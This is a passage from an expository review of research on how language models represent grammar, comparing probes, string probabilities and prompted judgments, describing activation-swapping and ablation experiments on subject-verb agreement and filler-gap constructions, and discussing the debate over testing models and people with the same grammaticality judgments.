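The choice of measure can even decide which method comes out ahead. Wang and colleagues scored their probes and the string probabilities in the same two ways on a set of Dutch pairs:

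| Model | Pairs: probability | Pairs: probe | AUC: probability | AUC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75% | 69% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 77% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 73% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.73 |

In all four models, probability scoring did better than the probe on pairs of sentences but worse on single sentences. If the researchers had reported only pairs, they would have concluded that the probe finds less than the probabilities show. Comparing a probe's results on single sentences with probability scores on pairs therefore can't establish how much grammar the outputs miss.

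### Do better parse trees go with better grammar?

If probes measure the knowledge behind a model's outputs, models with higher probe scores should also do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. They used probes of sentence structure rather than grammaticality:

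- A structural probe of Hewitt and Manning's type estimates how many links separate two words in the parse tree.
- An orthogonal structural probe does the same but restricts how the probe can transform the activations.
- A head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on.

The researchers fitted the probes on newspaper sentences that a parser had analysed. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's input vector from its later activations. They then applied the probes to the good sentence in every BLiMP pair and measured the share of links each probe found. Finally, they fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

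BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error.

| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A β₁ of 0.133 means that a 10-point higher probe score is associated with about 1.3 points higher BLiMP accuracy. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the probe score explains, with a small penalty that can make it negative. None of the three relationships was statistically significant.

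Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 13 kinds of grammatical rule separately. The head-word probe didn't predict accuracy on any of them, and the two structural probes predicted it on only one, the agreement of words like *herself* with the noun they refer to.

Even the one success may be a coincidence. As a control, the researchers trained another probe to recover the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. These distances mainly reflect word meaning, yet the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular forms such as *broke* and *broken* (p = 0.009). If a probe for word meaning can predict one kind of grammatical accuracy, a single correlation is weak evidence that the models rely on parse trees.

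### The spread of scores

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that their probes do "not at all" predict performance on minimal pairs, which is a stronger claim than their regression supports. The result for the structural probe implies a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. With 32 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because many of the models belong to the same families, such as the four sizes of GPT-2.

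Such a relationship is harder to detect when scores fall in a narrow range. If most models have similar accuracy on BLiMP, small differences caused by tokenization or the choice of templates can outweigh those due to grammar. Agarwal and colleagues note this problem for the head-word probe, where BLiMP accuracy varied too little for any prediction. A stronger test could include the same models at early stages of training, when both scores should vary far more.

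Limited spread is a poorer explanation for another of their results, on four difficult sets where the models' scores varied substantially. Two of these sets test agreement across a distracting noun, as in *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina* and its ungrammatical version with *aggravates*. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the structural probe found the critical link, here the one between *prints* and *aggravate*. The other two sets test sentences with words like *what*, where the critical link is between the question word and the verb whose object it is.

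If models choose the right verb by using this link, they should tend to get a pair right when the probe finds the link and wrong when it doesn't. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

That range is close to chance agreement on hard material. If the probe finds the link in 80% of the sentences and the model gets 60% of the pairs right, the two outcomes would match in 56% of cases even if they were unrelated. If the model gets only half the pairs right, the chance match is 50%, however good the probe is. Depending on the two accuracies, a 60% match could still reflect a real but weak connection, which Cohen's kappa would show more clearly than the match rate.

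A broader check of individual sentences also found little link between the probe's scores and the model's accuracy. For each model and BLiMP set, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probe's scores on pairs the model got right with its scores on pairs the model got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models, out of 32, with significantly better parse trees for the pairs they got right.

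### Parse trees and grammaticality are different targets

These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, who asked whether probe scores are higher than output scores on average. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether the two scores correlate across models. A probe could score 97% on every model, for example, and its scores then wouldn't predict which model does best on minimal pairs.

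The two studies also probe for different things. A grammaticality probe has to separate good sentences from bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues applied their parse-tree probes only to good sentences, so those probes never had to detect an error. A model can link *prints* to *aggravate* and still use the wrong verb form, because it must also track whether *prints* is plural. It might also choose the right form without representing the whole tree in the way the probe is designed to detect.

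Most links in a sentence are also irrelevant to any one rule. In the sentence about the prints, a probe loses a point for missing the link between *every* and *vase*, which does not affect the verb. The test of critical links avoids this problem but depends on how linguists draw the tree. The researchers used an annotation scheme that links the subject of *have alarmed* to *alarmed*, although *have* is the word that agrees with the subject. They had to drop such sentences, which left 236 pairs in one of the agreement sets and 345 in the other.

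It is therefore reasonable to expect grammaticality probes to predict BLiMP accuracy better than parse-tree probes do. Li and Kim's grammaticality probes worked on far more BLiMP sets in some models than in others, so a regression on those models would at least cover a wide range of probe scores. A clear relationship between probe scores and accuracy would support using probes to compare models, but it wouldn't show that a model uses the probed information when it chooses a word. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

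### Analogies in sermons and stories

The gap between probing and prompting can vary greatly between tasks. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on another linguistic ability, recognizing analogies. One task used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, in which an expert had marked passages with parallel wording, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". Each method had to rank passages from a sermon by how parallel they were to a given passage from the same sermon. The other task used 872 short stories that illustrate proverbs. Two stories counted as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb, even if one was about a chief executive and the other about a burned turkey.

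The researchers scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the true matches come first. Suppose a passage has two true matches, ranked first and fourth. The top candidate is correct, and two of the top four are, so the average precision for this passage is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The final score is the mean of these values over all the test items.

| Method | Sermons | Stories |
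|---|---|---|
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, probed | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, prompted | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters, prompted | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues take the sermon result to mean that Llama encodes parallel wording but fails to use this knowledge when prompted. The two commercial models did nearly as well when prompted as the probe did using Llama's activations, so McGovern and colleagues see nothing in the task that rules out a good answer. For the stories, they conclude that Llama encodes the analogies weakly and has equally weak access to them.

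Supervision explains little of the gap on the sermons, because cosine similarity between two passages' activations, which needs no labels, scored 0.89. A more serious problem is that parallel passages are usually close together. A method that used only the distance between two passages scored 0.984. Adding the activations left the score at 0.984, so they contributed almost nothing beyond the distance.

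Neighbouring passages are likely to have similar activations partly because they share a context, so a probe can do well by detecting closeness. The prompts did not offer the same shortcut, because McGovern and colleagues shuffled the candidates to remove clues about position and gave the model only 50 tokens of surrounding text. The probe and the prompted model therefore had different information, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 doesn't measure how much rhetorical knowledge prompting missed.

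The agreement on the stories is doubtful too. The researchers also measured how often a model scored a true match above a false one, where guessing gives 50%. The prompted Llama models scored 49% and 45% on the stories and 47% and 48% on the sermons, no better than guessing. The two average precision scores of 0.35 may mean that the probe was also close to guessing, or that the methods had different proportions of true matches to rank, which affects average precision.

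The commercial models did far better on the stories than the probe of Llama, which suggests that the probe's low score reflects Llama's limits more than the difficulty of the task. But outside researchers can't probe commercial models, so it is unknown whether their activations contain knowledge that their answers don't show. For Llama, a better test on the sermons would use false matches that are as close to the original passage as the true ones, so that distance couldn't help either method.

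## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose the activation for the subject of a sentence has only two numbers. The first is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second is +1 for a person and −1 for a thing. A later layer sets the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of *are* and *is* to

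3 × first number + 0 × second number.

A probe could read either property with perfect accuracy. Changing the first number from +1 to −1 moves the log ratio from +3 to −3, which makes *is* about 20 times as likely as *are*. Changing the second number has no effect on the verb, or on anything else if no other calculation gives that number any weight. A model might contain such unused information because a vector that identifies a word also reveals many of the word's properties, whether or not later layers use them.

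To find out which information a model uses, researchers change its activations while it runs and observe the output. There are four common ways to do this.

| Intervention | Evidence of use in the probabilities | Evidence of use in prompted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction a probe reads | the preference for the right verb shrinks | judgments become less accurate |
| Swap in activations from the other sentence of a minimal pair | the preference moves to the other sentence's verb | the verdict changes to fit the swapped property |
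| Add a direction, such as the plural average minus the singular average | *are* becomes more likely | the model accepts *are* more readily |
| Disable units, setting some of the numbers to zero or to their average | accuracy on minimal pairs falls | accuracy of the answers falls |

In each case, the effect should also be larger than the effect of a random change of the same size, because damaging almost any part of a model makes its output somewhat worse.

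### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made BERT "forget" a property and measured how well it still predicted words. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove from every activation the part that the probe reads.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove that part too, until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
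4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and count how often it predicts the right word.

For a probe that reads a single direction w, scaled to length 1, step 2 replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

If h is (3, 2) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). The other number stays as it was.

As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

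| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, such as subject | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech is the clearest case of information the model uses, since removing it did far more damage than the random control. The probes could also detect where phrases began and ended, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score does not imply that a model uses the property.

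They also count grammatical role among the properties BERT uses, but the evidence for this is weaker. The test removed 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions. Removing that many destroys nearly all the information, whichever directions are chosen, and the random control did almost as much damage.

The result for phrases also needs qualifying, because BERT's input included the words it was predicting, which is why it got 94% of them right. When the researchers hid the words, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word. It may also have used them in earlier layers, since this experiment changed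 only the last one.

### Swapping *key* and *keys*

A swap can test a grammatical rule more directly. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used one to trace how a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters makes a verb agree with its subject. They averaged the results over 192 sentence pairs like this one:

1. Run the model on *The key to the cabinet* and subtract the log probability of *are* from that of *is*. The average gap is +3.48, so *is* is about 32 times as likely.
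2. Run it on *The keys to the cabinet* and save the activations. The gap is now −3.48.
3. Run it on *The key to the cabinet* again, but overwrite some of the activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure the gap again.

After the swap, the gap was −2.29. The model was still processing a sentence about one key, but *are* was now about ten times as likely as *is*. As a share of the full distance between the two sentences, the shift was

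(3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 ≈ 83%.

Swapping a plural subject for a singular one works in the same way, with the verbs exchanged.

Each layer of a Transformer contains several copies of the self-attention mechanism, called heads, which move information between tokens. It also contains a small neural network, made of units called neurons, that processes each token separately. For the swap, the researchers had to overwrite only ten neurons at the subject, one head that carries the subject's number to the last word, and eight neurons at that word that help choose the verb.

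Swapping the output of that head alone produced 68% of the full shift. The researchers searched this output, a vector of 256 numbers, for the single direction that mattered most. Swapping only the value along this direction produced 71% of the full shift, while swapping everything else in the vector produced −3%, a slight shift the wrong way. The model therefore uses this direction, which carries grammatical information, to choose a verb.

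Yao and colleagues also tested how far the model depends on these parts by replacing their activations with averages. The gap fell 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. Some preference for the right verb remained, partly because another head carries the subject's number, though more weakly. The same parts worked about as well on 80 sentence pairs based on Wikipedia, but not on sentences with an added adverb. The researchers chose the parts partly by hand and don't regard them as the whole mechanism.

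Their results from earlier in training show that a test score reveals little about the mechanism behind it. The model chose correctly in 99.0% of pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and in 94.8% at the end. At first, two heads in a later layer were mostly responsible for its choices, but by step 18,000 the head described above had become the most important.

### One direction for several constructions

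In *I know who the man liked*, the verb doesn't have its usual object after it, but *I know that the man liked* still needs one, such as *him*. The BLiMP pairs with *what* and *that* have the same contrast. Linguists call *who* a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. Many other constructions have the same pattern, including *It was the boy that the man liked*.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether Pythia models handle seven such constructions in a shared way. They swapped activations along one direction a of length 1:

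b′ = b + (s · a − b · a)a.

Here b is the activation from the sentence they alter, and s is the activation from the sentence they copy from. If a is (1, 0), b is (−1, 3) and s is (2, 5), the result is (2, 3), which takes its value along a from s and keeps the rest of b.

They trained a direction, keeping the model's parameters fixed, so that the swap would make the model continue as if it had read the other sentence. After a swap from the *who* sentence to the *that* sentence, for example, a full stop should become more likely than *him*. They then trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh.

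In sentences with one clause, the swaps had significantly larger effects on the held-out constructions than on two controls at every position tested. One control was verb agreement, and the other was a choice between a full stop and *him* that depended only on whether the verb takes an object, as *liked* does and *ran* does not. A direction that only made full stops more likely would have affected the second control too.

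The sharing was incomplete. The effect was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, although this doesn't affect the grammar. Directions learned from common constructions tended to work well on rarer ones, but those learned from single clauses transferred poorly across the boundary between two clauses. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka swapped the activations of whole components instead and also found that filler-gap constructions share a mechanism in a small part of the model.

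### Adding a direction

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, doesn't require a second sentence. A researcher could average the activations of many plural subjects, subtract the average for singular ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations at *key*. If the model uses this direction, *are* should become steadily more likely as the multiple grows.

Li and Kim computed their grammaticality direction as a difference between averages, and they mention that other researchers steer models with such differences. But adding the direction at the full stop, where they usually measured it, could not change the sentence's probability, because the model has already assigned every word its probability by then. Adding it there might still affect the next sentence, or the answer to a question about this one.

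Information can affect the choice between *are* and *is* only if it is present before the verb. At that point the sentence contains no error, and Li and Kim's probes did about as well there as probes fitted on shuffled labels. The model needs the subject's number (singular or plural), which is what Yao and colleagues found. A grammaticality direction may therefore be a result, rather than a cause, of the processing that makes good sentences more probable.

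### Disabling units

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) used a probe to choose which units to disable in an older, pre-Transformer model. The probe used the model's units to predict how deeply nested each point in a sentence was, and it gave a few of them unusually large weights. Disabling those few made the model worse at agreement across an intervening noun. In four of five tests, performance fell significantly more than when random sets of the same size were disabled. So a probe can lead researchers to information that a model does use.

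Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the idea to all 67 BLiMP sets and seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each set, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activity differed most between good and bad sentences. When they set those units to zero, accuracy on the other half fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when they disabled random units.

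Two models, Gemma and Mistral, account for much of that average. Their accuracy fell by 20.91 and 12.72 points, compared with an average of 3.9 points in the other five models. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 0.76 points, less than the average fall for random units.

When the researchers repeated the search on the other half of the pairs, between 63% and 95% of the units were the same, depending on the set. But disabling the units did not cause larger losses in the sets where they were most consistent. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a kind of error without contributing much to the model's preference for the correct sentence. The method may also have missed important units, because it chose units by their activity at the last token, which comes too late to affect the sentence's probability.

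Different kinds of agreement, such as *these dogs* and *dogs bark*, shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while agreement and other rules shared 6% to 8%. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 sets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against general-purpose syntax units. The finding is compatible with the shared direction that Boguraev and colleagues found, because a direction can be spread over many units that each contribute little.

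### Effects on the model's answers

All of these experiments measured predictions of words or sentences. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) measured prompted judgments instead. They gave six models ten labelled examples and asked for a *Yes* or *No* on a new sentence. Some sentences followed the grammar of English, Italian or Japanese, and others followed artificial rules based on counting words. One such rule always makes *doesn't* the fifth word, as in *a woman reads a doesn't chapter*.

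For each grammar, the researchers estimated which neurons most influenced the choice between *Yes* and *No*. They then disabled the top 1% by replacing their activations with averages. Accuracy on each type of grammar, natural or counting-rule, fell more when they disabled the neurons for that type than when they disabled the neurons for the other. This makes it unlikely that they had just damaged the models' ability to answer questions. The pattern was clear in four of the models, but not in Llama 2 or the smallest Qwen.

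The neurons for English also mattered when the researchers replaced all the words with invented ones, so they don't depend on familiar vocabulary. However, the researchers made the errors in the natural grammars by reversing the last two words, as in *a woman reads chapter a*, so the results may not extend to subtler mistakes.

None of these studies measured both string probabilities and explicit judgments after the same intervention. Doing so could help explain why Song and colleagues found weak correlations between the two. Researchers could ask a model whether *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* is acceptable and swap in a singular subject while the model reads the sentence. If both measures depend on the same record of the subject's number, *are* should become less likely and the model should become more likely to answer *No*. If only the probability changes, the judgment probably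 depends on information from elsewhere in the model.

### Unusual activations and backup pathways

An intervention can also mislead by producing activations that never occur in normal use. If a unit's value is always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes information but also gives later layers a value they never received in training. Replacing it with the average is a smaller change, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that this also did more damage than disabling random units. Swapping in values from a real sentence can still create an unnatural combination, such as a plural subject's number alongside the other activations for *key*. Disabling some parts disrupts the whole model, which is why Yao and colleagues left out the first layer's neurons at the subject.

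Backup pathways cause the opposite problem, because intervening on a part the model normally uses may have little effect. Suppose two heads both carry the subject's number and the model needs only one of them to choose the verb. Disabling either one alone will change nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, may have met such a case in the smallest GPT-2. Four of its heads tend to give the most weight to a verb's subject. The researchers forced these heads to attend only to a different noun, such as *window* in *The woman by the window is*, and compared the probabilities of *amused* and *dusty* as the next word. They measured the model's preference for the true subject as

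σ = (P − P_window) / (P_woman − P_window).

P is the probability of *amused* when the only alternative is *dusty*. The other two terms are this probability calculated after *The window is* and after *The woman is*. If P is 0.85 in the full sentence, 0.1 after *The window is* and 0.9 after *The woman is*, then σ is 0.75 / 0.8, or about 0.94.

That was also the average in the unaltered model. Forcing all four heads onto the wrong noun lowered it only to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. On this measure, the effect was not significantly larger than that of redirecting four random heads, but it was when the researchers compared the probabilities of all possible next words.

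Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject also reaches the prediction by other routes, or that the heads mattered earlier in training but no longer do. The changes Yao and colleagues observed during training make the second explanation plausible. The two studies also chose their heads differently. Yao and colleagues picked the head whose activations had the largest effect on the verb, while the four heads in GPT-2 were chosen for where they attend. Like a high probe score, their attention pattern shows that part of the model tracks the subject, but not that later layers depend on that part.

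## Should models take the same grammar tests as people?

Asking for judgments is the only one of the three methods that works on people as well as models. Nobody can record the probability a speaker gives a sentence, so linguists ask speakers to judge it. To find out whether a model handles grammar as people do, it seems fair to ask the model for the same judgments. But the choice of test can decide the result, as it did for many smaller models. Two groups of researchers have argued about this since 2023, largely over one set of 80 sentences.

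### Eighty sentences, ten times each

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, chose eight grammatical phenomena and took five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Four of the phenomena were agreement across a distracting noun, superfluous pronouns, the order of adjectives and the order of adverbs. Here are ungrammatical examples of the other four, some of them shortened:

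| Phenomenon | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphora | \*The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves | *foreman* is singular |
| Center embedding | \*The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later | the athlete has no verb |
| Comparatives | \*Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did | one sister is not a number of couples |
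| Negative polarity | \*The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism | *no* is in the wrong place to allow *ever* |

They asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each model judged every sentence ten times, for a total of 800 judgments per model. Eighty native speakers answered the same question by pressing C for correct or N for not correct. Each person judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times each.

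| Model | Correct | "Yes" answers | Correct on grammatical | Correct on ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because half the sentences were grammatical. No model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, while people did well above chance on both kinds.

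The models' answers were also unstable. On average, a model gave its less common answer to a sentence 1.84 times out of ten, where five would be an even split. People changed their answers less often on ungrammatical sentences. They also became more consistent and more accurate as the sentences were repeated, but the models generally did not.

Some of this instability comes from the settings. Dentella and colleagues used the models' default settings, under which a model picks its words partly at random. If it gives *yes* a probability of 87% each time, two successive answers will differ about 23% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13), which is close to the rate they observed. With the randomness turned off, the same model would answer *yes* every time. Dentella and colleagues reply that randomness should affect only how a model phrases its answer, not whether the answer is true. They have a point,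 because a confident model would put nearly all the probability on one answer and rarely change it.

But instability doesn't explain the low accuracy. When the researchers kept only each model's more common answer to each sentence, the share of *yes* answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the ungrammatical sentences fell.

### The same sentences in pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a second version of each of the 80 sentences, changing only the feature under test, and compared the probabilities of the two versions. They had these probabilities only for davinci2 and davinci3.

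Both models now scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding. People had trouble with center embedding too, judging only 47.1% of those sentences correctly.

Hu and colleagues also compared the probabilities with people's judgments of individual sentences. The more improbable a sentence was relative to its partner, the less often people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

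These correlations are less impressive than they look, because half the sentences were ungrammatical. Suppose people accept 85% of the grammatical sentences and 35% of the ungrammatical ones on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. A model whose scores only separated the two groups would have a correlation of −0.78. To show that models and people tend to accept the same ungrammatical sentences, researchers would need a correlation within each group.

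A third comparison kept the judgment task but made the conditions more equal for people and models. In the original experiment, people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer freely and the researchers interpreted their answers. Hu and colleagues gave the models the instruction people had seen, to respond with C or N. The bias towards *yes* disappeared in every model except davinci2. The two GPT-3 models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the people.

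Both sides found that davinci2 and davinci3 failed when asked for judgments. The two sides disagree about what the failure means, given that the same models ranked nearly all the pairs correctly.

### One standard or two?

Leivada and colleagues, the three researchers who ran the first test, replied that Hu and colleagues had held people and models to different standards. People had to decide whether a sentence broke a rule without another sentence to compare it with. The models only had to assign one string a lower probability than another, without any instruction to judge grammar.

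No language model could provide the probability threshold demanded in the reply, but the complaint about unequal tests doesn't depend on that demand. Leivada and colleagues also object to asking which of two sentences is *more* grammatical, since a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. Millière answers that the strength of a preference within a pair can still reveal graded knowledge, even if grammaticality has no degrees. When exactly one of the two sentences breaks a rule, a forced choice between them doesn't require degrees of grammaticality.

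*Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024) extends the argument. It points out that a probability is a number, and that people interpret a low one as a sign of bad grammar. It also describes a "human-like paradox", in which researchers call the models human-like but reject the tests that work for humans as unsuitable for models.

The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because a model could resemble people in which sentences it treats as well formed but differ from them in how well it can report on them. Linguists already accept that people differ in this ability, and they don't conclude that people who have less of it lack a grammar. Dentella and colleagues noted in 2023 that speakers with little schooling in their language may find it harder to reflect on it, so researchers often tell them to judge by how they speak rather than by official rules.

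Researchers can also remove the inequality by having people judge pairs, as the people who checked BLiMP's labels did. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, had models choose between the sentences in 150 pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry*. The models' choices came close to human judgments, especially for pairs that test word forms and basic syntax, and the style of prompt made little difference.

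### Who decides what is grammatical?

Dentella and colleagues scored both people and models against labels from the linguistics literature. They attributed people's disagreements with the labels mainly to tiredness, distraction and some variation between speakers. Hu and colleagues found that the disagreements were systematic. On the anaphora sentences, one group of people followed the labels and another accepted everything. The second group may simply use *themselves* for one person, as many English speakers do, in which case they would find a sentence about a foreman who saved themselves grammatical. People also accepted *Gary still perhaps drives to work*, which was labelled ungrammatical, 43% of the time. Only ten people judged each phenomenon, so these figures are rough.

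Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, tested the labels on more people. They took seven sentences that Dentella and other colleagues had used in a later paper to illustrate the models' mistakes, and had 120 people rate them from 1 to 7. Four of the results were:

| Sentence | Label | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs dogs dog dog dogs | grammatical | 2.08 |
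| The key to the drawers are on the table | ungrammatical | 4.71 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have | ungrammatical | 4.85 |
| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack | ungrammatical | 1.71 |

The first sentence means that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs, and few readers will work that out without help. With 4 as the middle of the scale, the average rating contradicted the label for five of the seven sentences. (Goldberg and colleagues count six, apparently including one with an average of 3.76.) The judgments of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which the earlier paper had counted as errors, agreed with people more often than the labels did.

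These people may still know that a verb agrees with its subject. Many would probably correct *are* to *is* if someone pointed out the error. The labels may therefore describe people's competence better than their quick ratings do. But scoring models on their quick answers while excusing people's errors as slips is not an equal comparison.

Goldberg and colleagues also showed that GPT-4o's ratings depend on the instructions. They wrote new versions of the seven sentences, in case the old ones were in its training data, and asked it to rate them in two ways. When it received the same instructions as people, its ratings were on the same side of the midpoint as theirs for five of the seven sentences. When the researchers asked for the ratings "professional linguists would provide", it agreed with five of the seven labels, and it gave the new version of the sentence about dogs a 7 instead of a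 2. Seven sentences are very few, but a change that large shows that a model can apply more than one standard of correctness. A prompt that says only "grammatically correct" doesn't specify which standard to use.

### Later models

The three models in the first experiment are long obsolete. In September 2023, Dentella and colleagues repeated half of the experiment, using the four phenomena in the table of examples, with Google's Bard and the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%. It did better than people on grammatical sentences, at 93.5%, but worse on ungrammatical ones, at about 67% (calculated from its other two figures). When given the same sentence again, GPT-4 changed its answer 12.5% of the time and people 9.6%.

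Dentella and colleagues conclude that larger models do better but are still not sensitive to grammar in the way people are. However, the gap had become small, and when they counted only the more common answer to each sentence, the difference in accuracy between GPT-4 and people was no longer significant. They also warn that the 2023 results were already public, so the newer models may have seen the test sentences. Models in any later test that reuses those sentences may have seen them too.

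Other researchers have since tried different sentences. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 rate 80 sets of sentences in English and Norwegian. GPT-4 made no errors on English word-order inversion or on sentences like *Which report did you file without reading?*, where one question word serves two verbs. It scored 83% on English sentences that question two joined clauses at once, as in *What did Mary buy and John sell?*, but 29% on Norwegian sentences of the same kind, a weakness that testing only in English would not have revealed.

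In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting. In a list of 16 sentences, it rejected all 11 that the researchers considered ungrammatical, but also three of the five they considered grammatical. If anything, this is the opposite of the old bias towards *yes*, though Murphy and colleagues caution that the sample was small and unsystematic.

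Their labels are also open to dispute. One of the three sentences was *Jimmy expected himself to win Saul*, which they defend by supposing that Saul is a pet or a robot that Jimmy might win as a prize. Without that story, most people would probably reject the sentence too.

Two of the model's other errors show why human answers for the same sentences matter. It accepted *Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have*, which may well be an error people share, since they rated a similar sentence about Russia 4.85. It also accepted *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*, but people rated a very similar sentence about the clinic 1.71. Both answers are wrong according to the labels, but only the second looks unlike a person's.

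### Fair tests for different minds

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should compare people and machines as carefully as psychologists compare adults with infants or chimpanzees. A baby who drops a toy seems not to know that it will fall, yet babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface.

Firestone draws three guidelines from research on vision:

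- Put human limits on the machine. Tiny changes to an image can make a vision system mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers made the system view images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool it were large enough to look doglike to people as well.
- Put the machine's limits on people. A system that labels a pattern of bars "crossword puzzle" seems absurd until one learns that it has to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such a list tended to agree with it.
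- Use different tasks when the same task would not measure the same thing. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water and children stickers, because a rat has no use for a sticker.

The guideline about different tasks allows people to give judgments while models give probabilities, provided both reveal the same knowledge. The two sides disagree about whether they do, so the guideline can't settle the dispute over grammar by itself.

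Dentella and colleagues anticipated this defence in 2023. They warned that if critics can dismiss any test a model fails as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language becomes impossible to refute. Firestone's example of the chimpanzee Nim suggests an answer. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised Nim among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its syntax, which was much better evidence than a failure to speak English would have been. Models can also fail minimal-pair tests, as the 2019 models did when they preferred *Brett knew that many waiters find*. The claim becomes impossible to refute only if critics keep changing the test until the model passes.

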